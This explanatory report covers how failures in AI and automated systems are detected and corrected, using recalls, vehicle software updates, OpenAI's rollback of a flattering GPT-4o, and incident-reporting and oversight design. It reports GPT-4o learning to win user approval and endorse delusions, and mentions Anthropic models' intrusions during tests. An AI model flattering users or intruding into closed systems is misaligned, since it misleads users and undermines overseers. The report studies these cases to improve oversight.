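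It is also unclear how much harm the delay caused. According to Sleep Review, Philips concluded from its tests that the sleep machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm. Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026) says that additional tests requested by the FDA confirmed the earlier results, while tests on the ventilators continued. If Philips is right about the sleep machines, stopping treatment may have harmed some patients more than the foam would have.

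### Recalls of AI devices

The count of 182 AI device recalls that Reuters cited comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so one fault shared by five devices could count as five recalls.

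Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. At the time of the study, 108 recalls (59%) remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. GAO found a similar share of all device recalls ongoing (62%), although the two studies cover different periods. Some of the faulty software in the unresolved recalls may already have been corrected without the FDA recording it.

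*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examines what went wrong with recalled devices. It compares 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other devices that reached the market by the same route, known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is similar to one already on sale.

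| Recorded cause | AI devices | Other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Manufacturing process design | 7% | 2% |
| Control of the manufacturing process | 7% | 11% |
| Faulty material or component | 1% | 11% |

AI devices naturally have more software faults than bandages or hip implants, so it is fairer to compare them with other software. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that software design caused 32% of recalls for software-related devices. But they identified those devices partly by searching for the word "software" in the recorded cause, which would raise that percentage.

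"Software design" is also a broad category. It could cover a model that misreads scans of one group of patients or a program that attaches a correct result to the wrong patient's file. The first might require retraining and new clinical tests, while the second might need only a small change to the code. The recorded causes come mainly from the makers' investigations, and for nearly a quarter of the AI recalls the database lists the cause only as still under investigation by the maker.

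Seven of the 162 recalls (4%) involved software changes or poor control of them. The true share may be higher, because a fault introduced by an update could also be classified under software design.

### Whether early recalls are good news

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) happened within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Such early recalls could mean makers are selling poorly tested products, or they are finding faults quickly.

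Part of the pattern comes from the short time that many AI devices have been on sale. A device cleared in 2023, for example, could not have had a recall in its third year by November 2024. But the risk of a first recall also seems to be highest at the start. After allowing for different lengths of follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that makers recall 3.4% of AI devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

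There is good evidence that inadequate testing contributes to recalls. The 510(k) route doesn't require tests on patients before sale, and Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. They did not adjust for how many hospitals use each device. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon, but the companies' products may also have more users who could notice a fault.

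Early recalls also suggest that detection works for at least some faults. If a design fault is present from the first day of sale, a recall six months later means someone found it and acted in that time. By comparison, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study of 193 high-risk treatment devices, 35% of which had serious recalls, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. Most of those devices were implants, whose faults may take years to appear, so their later recalls don't show that makers of AI devices are more vigilant.

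Recall dates can't show whether recalls remove faulty devices from use, because they cover only the faults that somebody found. Suppose one group of 100 devices contains 20 faulty ones. The makers find and recall ten of them in the first year and never find the rest. Another group of 100 contains ten faulty ones, and the makers find and recall them all in the first year. Both groups have ten early recalls, but the first still has ten faulty devices in use.

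Public reports don't show how many faults remain, since about half of the recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied had no such reports. To find out, someone would have to test a random sample of devices that makers have not recalled, the way researchers tested Epic's sepsis model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Makers would then have to check devices that nobody has complained about, although the FDA would need enough staff to read the results.

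## Whether software updates correct failures

Much of the work in a device recall goes into finding the faulty devices and getting their owners to act. A company that can correct its product with a software update avoids most of that work. It can update every connected device within days, without tracing heating pads it made six years ago or waiting for patients to register their machines. People can't be corrected this way, which is the strongest argument that machine failures are easier to correct than human ones.

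US vehicle recalls show how quickly updates can reach cars. Carmakers send quarterly progress reports on recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Three of these NHTSA reports cover Tesla recalls: *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) on its driver-assistance system, Autopilot; *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) on software that could fail to detect an unlatched hood; and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) on air bags that might tear. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

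| Recall | Type of fix | Vehicles recalled | Share fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, passing school buses | Software | 3,067 | 100% | 12 days |
| Tesla, Autopilot controls | Software | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | About two years |
| Tesla, unlatched hood | Software | 1,849,638 | 99.3% | Nearly two years |
| Tesla, air bag that may tear | Physical repair | 487 | 74.9% | About 17 months |

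The two-year figure for Autopilot is misleading, because Tesla had fixed 90% of the cars by its first quarterly report, less than five months after it filed the recall. In the air bag recall, 25% of the cars had been fixed by the first report. That recall is tiny and only one example, but anyone would expect repairs to go more slowly when owners have to bring in their cars.

These figures measure the share of copies that receive a correction, but not the share of failures it prevents in those copies. Both affect c, the share of corrections that work, in the formula for P. An update that reaches 99% of cars and prevents 30% of the failures in them eliminates about 30% of failures overall. A new part that reaches 75% of cars and prevents 95% of the failures in them eliminates about 71%.

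### Tesla's Autopilot recall

To find out whether an update corrected a failure, someone has to keep counting failures after it is installed. Road vehicles are a good case to study because they store detailed logs and companies must report certain crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires these reports for automated driving systems, which need no human driver, and for "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

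NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had allegedly been in use. Investigators studied 446 in detail, using video, crash recorders and data logs, and took the other 510 from reports under the order. They sorted 467 crashes into three types. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

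Many drivers had stopped paying attention. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers engaged.

The agency raised its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall on 12 December. The update enlarged the warnings in some models and checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations. It also suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. A new setting let drivers switch Autopilot on with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting, overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control.

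On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes in updated cars, which the agency learned of mainly through the Standing General Order. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that all three types of crash had continued, with nine, six and five cases respectively.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash, but they are poor evidence of whether it made crashes rarer. Reports under the order had included 216 crashes of these types in roughly a year before the recall, or about 17 a month. Comparing that rate with 20 crashes in four and a half months is biased in Tesla's favor, because cars received the update gradually, reports can arrive late and NHTSA called its count preliminary. The agency therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars using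 Autopilot with and without the update, which it could use to calculate crashes per mile.

NHTSA's engineers also tested cars with the camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla could therefore count a car as fixed when one of the five parts of the fix was inactive.

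By January 2026, Tesla had reported updating all but about 24,000 of the two million cars. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update worked.

### Why the crash reports don't settle it

Tesla's logs can't fully establish whether software updates correct failures, because the company doesn't learn of every crash. NHTSA found that Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off air bags or similar protection, and only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021 set off air bags. Investigators also found crashes with Autopilot switched on that Tesla had not learned of through its cars' data.

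In a later inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had reported some crashes late. Tesla had said it learned of some of these crashes through "Internal Data Process Review". This suggests that Tesla, like the device maker BD, found reportable events in data it already held.

According to Electrek, Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, and redacts the software version and the description of what happened from virtually all of them as confidential business information. Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can compare crashes before and after an update.

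The order has also become narrower. NHTSA amended it in April 2025, effective that June, according to the Department of Transportation. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. They still have to report crashes that involve a death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian. The change reduces reporting work but makes counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA sought approval in May 2026 for three more years of reporting.

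NHTSA has closed other inquiries after Tesla updated its software, but a closed inquiry is weak evidence that the update fixed the fault. In June 2026 it closed one into the loss of power steering in about 376,000 cars, citing Tesla's recall (Quartz, 2026). The update may well have worked, but Quartz gives no count of failures before and after it. In April, NHTSA closed another inquiry, into a feature for moving a parked car remotely. *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that it did so because the incidents were few and minor. That is a good reason to stop investigating, but it doesn't show what the updates achieved.

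### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in the autumn of 2025 some drove on before the bus had finished loading.

Waymo traced this to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses, and it had not caused this problem before. The release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Waymo later delivered the correction through the same rapid updating that had introduced the fault.

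| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records what it later identifies as the first case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry after a case in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its next normal release |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every car |
| 1 December | Austin's school district records its 20th violation |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
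| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes another bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 cars |

Waymo took 56 days to correct its fleet after the first case. It spent 38 of them recognising the fault, diagnosing it and deciding to act, and 12 updating the cars. This is much faster than medical device makers, which have taken years. Waymo could reach the cars easily because it owns them all.

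Waymo noticed the first case itself, and its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. When NHTSA opened its own inquiry in October, it wrote that earlier cases were likely, since the cars were driving about two million miles a week. The Atlanta case also led Austin's school district to check its own bus footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. The footage provided a count that didn't depend on Waymo's logs. The Standing General Order would not have provided one, because it covers crashes and not cases where a car passes a bus without hitting anyone.

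On 17 November, Waymo told the district that it had fixed the problem. Two weeks later the district recorded another violation and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

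At most 19 of those 24 came before the update, in about three months of school, and at least five came after it, in two months that included the winter holidays. These numbers are too small to show whether violations became rarer.

The correction may have fixed the fault it targeted while other causes remained. Waymo linked only 12 citations to that fault, fewer than Austin alone had recorded. The January case also had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes how the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. An update that stopped cars from making way for buses could not have prevented this.

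Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo. Investigators could trace the Waymo's decision to a single wrong answer, whereas probably nobody will ever find out why the five drivers didn't stop. This supports the claim that machine failures are easier to explain, but explaining one cause well did not end the failure.

Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's filing keeps the total confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

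"Most" is hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update, and the year after it had roughly 36 weeks of school. Even if the update had cut weekly incidents by 70%, most incidents could still have come after it. But if Waymo is right about March, and citations are a fair guide to incidents, the later cases were concentrated in the first few months. In that case, the November update must have cut incidents by much less than 70%, and later changes probably did more. Waymo's logs should contain every encounter with a bus, so the company could publish a failure rate for each software version.

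### The withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI corrected the overly flattering GPT-4o update within five days, faster than either car company corrected its fault. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

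OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company was monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) gives more weight to the public, describing widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. The failure was unusually easy to notice because millions of people were using the model and, unlike with a biased credit score, could see the problem in their own conversations.

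Before release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the trial results and later called this the wrong decision.

Better sampling wouldn't have removed one flaw in the trial. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it now suspects that this made the model more agreeable. Its user trials also rely partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in them.

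Restoring the old version of GPT-4o was a safe choice because OpenAI already knew how that version behaved, but it also undid whatever the update had improved. The old version may have had a milder form of the same fault, since OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI's account includes no measurement of flattery before, during or after the episode. OpenAI does promise to test for flattery before future releases, which would allow a comparison between versions.

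### A corrected model tested again

Public tests of whether a retrained model still has the original failure seem to be rare. Wong and colleagues ran one when they compared Epic's two sepsis models, though those models predict illness rather than produce language. They found that the correction had helped, but their results appeared about four years after Epic released the new version, so hospitals had to decide without those results whether to switch.

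The case of the health-risk algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs is almost the reverse of the Tesla case. Its manufacturer measured how well the fix worked, but nobody has published how widely it was deployed.

### Why a model is harder to correct than an ordinary program

When an ordinary program adds up an invoice wrongly, a programmer can often find the faulty line, change it and run the same invoice again. The program will then give the right total for that invoice every time. Ordinary software can be much messier than this, as Horizon was, but the basic method works.

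A model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers set automatically during training, so GPT-4o's flattery does not come from a particular line of code. OpenAI identified training changes that probably contributed to it, but called this an early assessment, and several of the changes may have mattered only in combination. Waymo's fault also arose from a combination of two features that had not caused the problem separately.

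Retraining can also unintentionally change other behaviour. A model trained to agree less may start contradicting users who are right. The GPT-4o update was itself meant to improve the model, partly by making better use of feedback. After a correction, the developer therefore has to test for the original failure and repeat its tests of everything else that matters.

A model can respond differently to the same request, so one good answer is little evidence that an update fixed a failure. Suppose a model fails in 1% of cases, and its developer retrains it and sees no failures in 100 trials. A model that hadn't improved would pass that test 37% of the time. The table shows how many trials are needed for an unchanged model to have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

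| Original failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Partial improvements take even more testing to confirm. If retraining halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the developer needs about 4,700 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many trials is easy for a chatbot if a program can recognise the failure, harder if a doctor has to judge each answer, and harder still for a car. Waymo tested its software around Austin's school buses in December 2025. If a test like that staged 50 encounters, for example, it would show no failures about 60% of the time even if the true failure rate were 1%.

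The trials also have to resemble real use. Staged encounters with a parked bus might never have included a remote worker giving the wrong answer. Logs help because a developer can run the new version many times on the situations in which the old version failed. Anthropic used a similar method when it restarted its models partway through the transcripts of their intrusions. The new version may have learned to handle only these old cases, so the developer also needs to test it on new ones.

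### Copies that the developer cannot update

Waymo and OpenAI could update every copy because they controlled the machines running their software. Many customers don't want a supplier to have that control. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may pin a version, which means it keeps using that version after the developer releases a newer one. It may do this because it has tested that version and an update that corrects one fault could introduce another. The GPT-4o update, for example, would have made a customer service tool worse overnight.

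Pinning a software version also preserves its faults. Many hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after the revised one came out. Some may have been slow to act, but switching also takes work, because each hospital has to choose a new alert threshold and check how many alerts it produces. A supplier can force the change by withdrawing the old version, but this may break products that depend on it.

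The developer has even less control once people have downloaded a model's weights. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but it can't change or delete the copies they already have, and it may not know who has them. It also doesn't receive their logs, so it may never learn how often the fault occurs. The recalled heating pads posed a similar problem, although heating pads eventually wear out. People also adapt downloaded models and share the results. Correcting the original doesn't correct these adapted versions, so each owner would have to repeat the correction and test it.

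Suppose that 60% of a model's use is on the developer's own servers, 25% is through pinned versions and 15% is through downloaded copies. The developer releases a correction that prevents 90% of failures wherever it is installed. If all the use on the developer's servers, half of the pinned use and a fifth of the downloaded use move to the new version, the correction reaches 75.5% of all use and prevents about 68% of failures. Making the correction fully effective would raise the share of failures prevented to 75.5%, while persuading everyone else to switch would raise it to 90%.

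Holding a model's weights can also help people correct failures. Users can repair a fault without waiting for the developer, and they can refuse an update that makes the model worse. Outside researchers can compare the old and new versions for as long as they like. If only the developer holds the weights, it can make that comparison impossible for everyone else by withdrawing a model from its servers.

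## Setting up incident logging for AI and testing it

The designers of an incident system for AI have to decide whether it is meant to help people learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and finds that few systems do both. The two goals conflict because people describe their mistakes most freely to someone who can't punish them, but a regulator needs names and evidence to punish wrongdoing. The usual solution is to run separate systems, as US aviation does. A company can similarly keep its incident reviews separate from its disciplinary process.

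### What counts as an incident

The narrowest definition of an incident counts only events that caused serious harm. A wider definition adds near misses, which are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. An organisation that ignores near misses may not have enough cases to see a pattern until several people have been hurt.

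The designer should list the events that count as near misses. For an AI agent, these might include a safeguard blocking a forbidden action, a person overruling an output that would have caused harm, or the agent reaching a system that should have been closed to it. Software can find most of these in a log.

It makes sense for companies to review their own near misses and send regulators only the patterns and the most serious cases. This would help address the usual objection that trivial reports will overwhelm their readers. Suppose a company has 20 harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each. At ten minutes apiece, the 6,000 near misses would take 1,000 hours to read, or about six months of one person's time. A large company could manage that, but a regulator that received as many from each of 100 companies would need about 50 full-time readers. The nuclear industry filters reports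 in roughly this way, with national systems passing on the incidents that other countries could learn from.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend that companies at first be required to report only a narrow set of severe events, while anyone could report other events voluntarily. The regulator would regularly review which events companies must report and expand the list as its capacity grew. They acknowledge that this approach could direct scarce staff towards more speculative dangers, although they also consider existing problems such as bias important.

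Bias also needs a different kind of incident definition, because it rarely appears as a single event. A statistical finding could count as an incident, such as a model's accuracy for one group of patients falling below an agreed level. Operators would then have to calculate accuracy by group on a schedule. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price (2026) wants hospitals to share good results as well as bad ones, so that others can copy what works.

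The definition of an incident has to be precise, because companies may take advantage of gaps. Some US states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies kept quiet about breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, states that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI law that covered only products on sale would have a similar gap, because it would not cover Claude's intrusions, which happened during tests.

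### Who searches the logs, and how often

Somebody has to be responsible for searching the logs. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations have to assign human oversight to trained people. They describe three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI-written report, a developer might watch for declining accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might require the developer to retrain the model. In this example, log review belongs mainly to the developer. It's probably the easiest of these jobs to neglect, because no individual patient is waiting for the result.

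The interval between searches limits how quickly anyone can find a failure. A monthly search that misses nothing still finds failures an average of about 15 days after they happen. A daily search cuts this to half a day. The more harm a system can do in a day, the stronger the case for searching daily or continuously.

Sidhu and colleagues make several sensible but untested proposals. Each operator would set a target for its average time to detection and call in an outside auditor if it misses the target. It would also decide how many false alarms and missed failures it can tolerate, and check its detector's settings every month or quarter and after each major update. Teams often use rules to suppress repetitive alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues would forbid any that hide severe alerts or unfamiliar kinds of problem.

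The number of reviewers follows from the number of alerts:

Reviewers needed = alerts per day × minutes per alert / minutes each reviewer can read per day

If the detector raises 400 alerts a day, each alert takes six minutes to review and each reviewer can read for five hours a day, the company needs eight reviewers. If it can pay for only three, it should make the detector less sensitive until it raises about 150 alerts a day, rather than let a backlog grow. Reviewers should also spend some of their time on sessions that the detector did not flag, in case it consistently misses some kinds of problem.

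Cost is a serious objection, particularly in health care. Price argues that US insurers rarely pay hospitals to monitor AI, so poorer hospitals can't afford to and richer ones have little reason to. Price cites an estimate of $90,000 to validate a kidney model and fit it into one hospital's routine, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it from scratch. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, could pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals share data on how well it performs. Hospitals could also share the work. The Coalition for Health AI, a nongovernmental group, has proposed a national network of laboratories to test and monitor models.

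More searching also intrudes more on people's private conversations and records. A company can reduce this by having software do the searching, showing reviewers only the flagged sessions, and recording who opens each one. Some intrusion will remain, because the flagged sessions may well be the most sensitive.

### Who reports, and to whom

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes running three kinds of reporting together, because each has gaps that the others can partly fill.

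| Kind of reporting | Who reports | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Companies, for incidents defined by law | Getting information from companies that would rather stay silent | Misses whatever the law leaves out |
| Voluntary | Companies, employees and professionals | Near misses and faults that the law doesn't cover | Patchy, and hard to compare |
| Citizen | Users, journalists and watchdog groups | Harm that the company can't see or won't report | Reporters rarely know which model was involved or why it failed |

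Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in US health care missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. A legal duty to report can fill these gaps and also reduce harm. When US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, according to the same research on data breaches. Companies may have improved their security because they knew they would have to report breaches.

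Aviation provides good evidence for collecting incident reports from several sources. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the databases of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. AI reporting is unlikely to do as well, because AI failures are harder to recognise than wildlife collisions and people are more likely to be blamed for them.

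Most people will complain to the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who'd had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Someone who gets bad advice from a bank's chatbot will probably complain to the bank, which may have built the chatbot on another company's model. The bank's contract with that company should therefore say which complaints the bank will forward. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems, though the others may have channels that these policies don't mention.

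Governments can create a new agency to receive the reports or use existing ones. Gailmard and colleagues prefer existing agencies where possible, so reports of a faulty diagnostic model would go to the FDA. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise expect that existing regulators could handle many of the problems that reports reveal. The risk is that reports end up scattered across agencies. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard to combine the data.

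A single office that receives AI incident reports and passes each one to the right agency would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea. The AI office could also look for links between reports. For example, the same fault in a general-purpose model might cause a wrong dose in a hospital and a wrong deadline in a law firm, and neither the medical nor the legal regulator would see the connection alone.

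If the law lets companies send a short notice first and the details later, they don't need to explain an incident within days, which they often say they can't do. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that links these reports with a single number and records when the incident began and when someone detected it. The reports would then show if a company files every report on time but usually takes six months to notice its failures.

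### Protecting people who report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the best-known model for confidential reporting. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. Because NASA does not regulate airlines, people have less reason to fear reporting to it. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report, and the FAA can't use the report to punish anyone, with some exceptions. Gailmard and colleagues note that people who report can also get immunity from penalties such as having their flying certificate suspended.

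ASRS started in 1975 and had received more than two million reports by 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim say that it has uncovered hazards that other sources missed. The volume of reports is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, since flying has become safer for many other reasons too.

The US rail regulator tried to copy ASRS, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. The number of companies doesn't show how many rail workers the system covered, but it suggests that confidentiality and a trusted operator are not enough. Wei and Heim attribute part of ASRS's success to the FAA involving the industry early in its design.

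There are reasons to doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their products cause harm in many industries, not just one. Some of the FAA's reporting programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. A regulator that worked as closely with AI developers as the FAA does with airlines might also put the developers' interests first.

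A pilot who reports a mistake is mainly worried about keeping a flying certificate, which the FAA can promise not to suspend. An engineer who reports a dangerous model is more likely to fear being fired or sued by an employer. NASA's kind of immunity wouldn't help with that, so AI workers need legal protection against retaliation, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and somewhere outside the company to send a report.

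Reports can be anonymous, so nobody knows who sent them, or confidential, so only the receiving body knows. Confidential reports are usually more useful for AI incidents, because an investigator will often have to ask the reporter which session they saw and what happened next. People too frightened to give their names should still be able to report anonymously.

Fear of lawsuits deters reporting too. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. They may not act as they said, but the concern is plausible. Such protection could hide evidence from people a company has harmed, though lawmakers can largely prevent this by protecting only the report and leaving the underlying log available to the courts. Gailmard and colleagues would also limit protection from penalties to companies that report promptly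 and openly and have not been wilfully negligent.

If courts can access the log, a company that fears lawsuits may record less. Wei and Heim describe companies doing this with other kinds of documentation. The duty to report therefore has to come with a legal duty to keep logs.

### Who can order a correction

Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. A log reviewer who finds an agent deleting customers' files needs to be able to stop the agent immediately, and a manager can decide later whether to restart it. Suspending a useful service can also hurt people, so the company should prepare smaller measures, such as restoring the previous version, switching off one tool or sending certain cases to a person.

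For slower failures, the company needs to agree on a threshold for acting before anything goes wrong. For example, a bank might stop using its loan model for new applicants if the default rate among approved borrowers rises by half. Otherwise, the company may be tempted to wait for more data once a problem appears, as the Australian regulator did with the ASR hip.

The company may refuse to act, so someone outside it needs the power to intervene. According to Gailmard and colleagues, several US agencies already have recall or enforcement powers that cover AI products, including the FDA for medical devices and NHTSA for cars. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents and make recommendations. It would resemble the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but can't regulate anyone. Wei and Heim argue that this independence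 makes companies more willing to cooperate. The agency would depend on others to carry out its recommendations, so regulators and companies should have to respond to each one publicly by a fixed date.

Regulation can also slow a correction down, because a changed medical device may need a new review. Price describes a way around this, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA is introducing. The maker explains in advance what it may change and how it will test each change, and can then make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of skin-lesion software for clinicians could add support for new smartphone cameras after testing them, but could not start selling the software directly to patients.

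A maker could use such a plan to get advance approval for retraining a model on cases it had missed. The plan can't cover a fault that requires a change nobody foresaw.

### Who confirms that the correction worked

A company that checks its own correction has an incentive to conclude that the correction worked. Outsiders can check more impartially, but only if they can see the records and test the corrected system. Until recently, AI developers gave outsiders little such access.

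Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models, sometimes with methods the teams chose themselves. This testing helps show what a model can do before release, but not whether the company notices failures afterwards. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had somewhat more access when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic supplied all of this, so METR still depended on the company's account of itself.

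Independent evaluators gained much more access to AI companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

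These arrangements are a real improvement, mainly because an evaluator inside the company can ask for records that the company did not think to offer. They still have limits:

- Six people can't read much of what Anthropic stores. The company's own search for intrusions covered about 481 million transcripts, so the evaluators will have to rely on samples and on software.
- Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, and METR can't order Anthropic to correct anything.
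- An agreed scope may leave out the part of the company where the failure is.
- A redaction can remove the detail that supports a conclusion. Evaluators should at least say when this has happened.

Companies also reasonably worry about security, since each outsider with access is another possible target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and attackers later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's computers would reduce the risk, but the company could then watch what they looked at.

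Most companies that build or use AI have no such evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems, which would let them do some checking without the company's invitation. These researchers could test whether a corrected chatbot still gave dangerous advice, but they couldn't see its logs.

An evaluator with access to the logs should withhold some of the failed cases from the developer, so that the new version can be tested on cases it wasn't trained on.

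### Planting known failures

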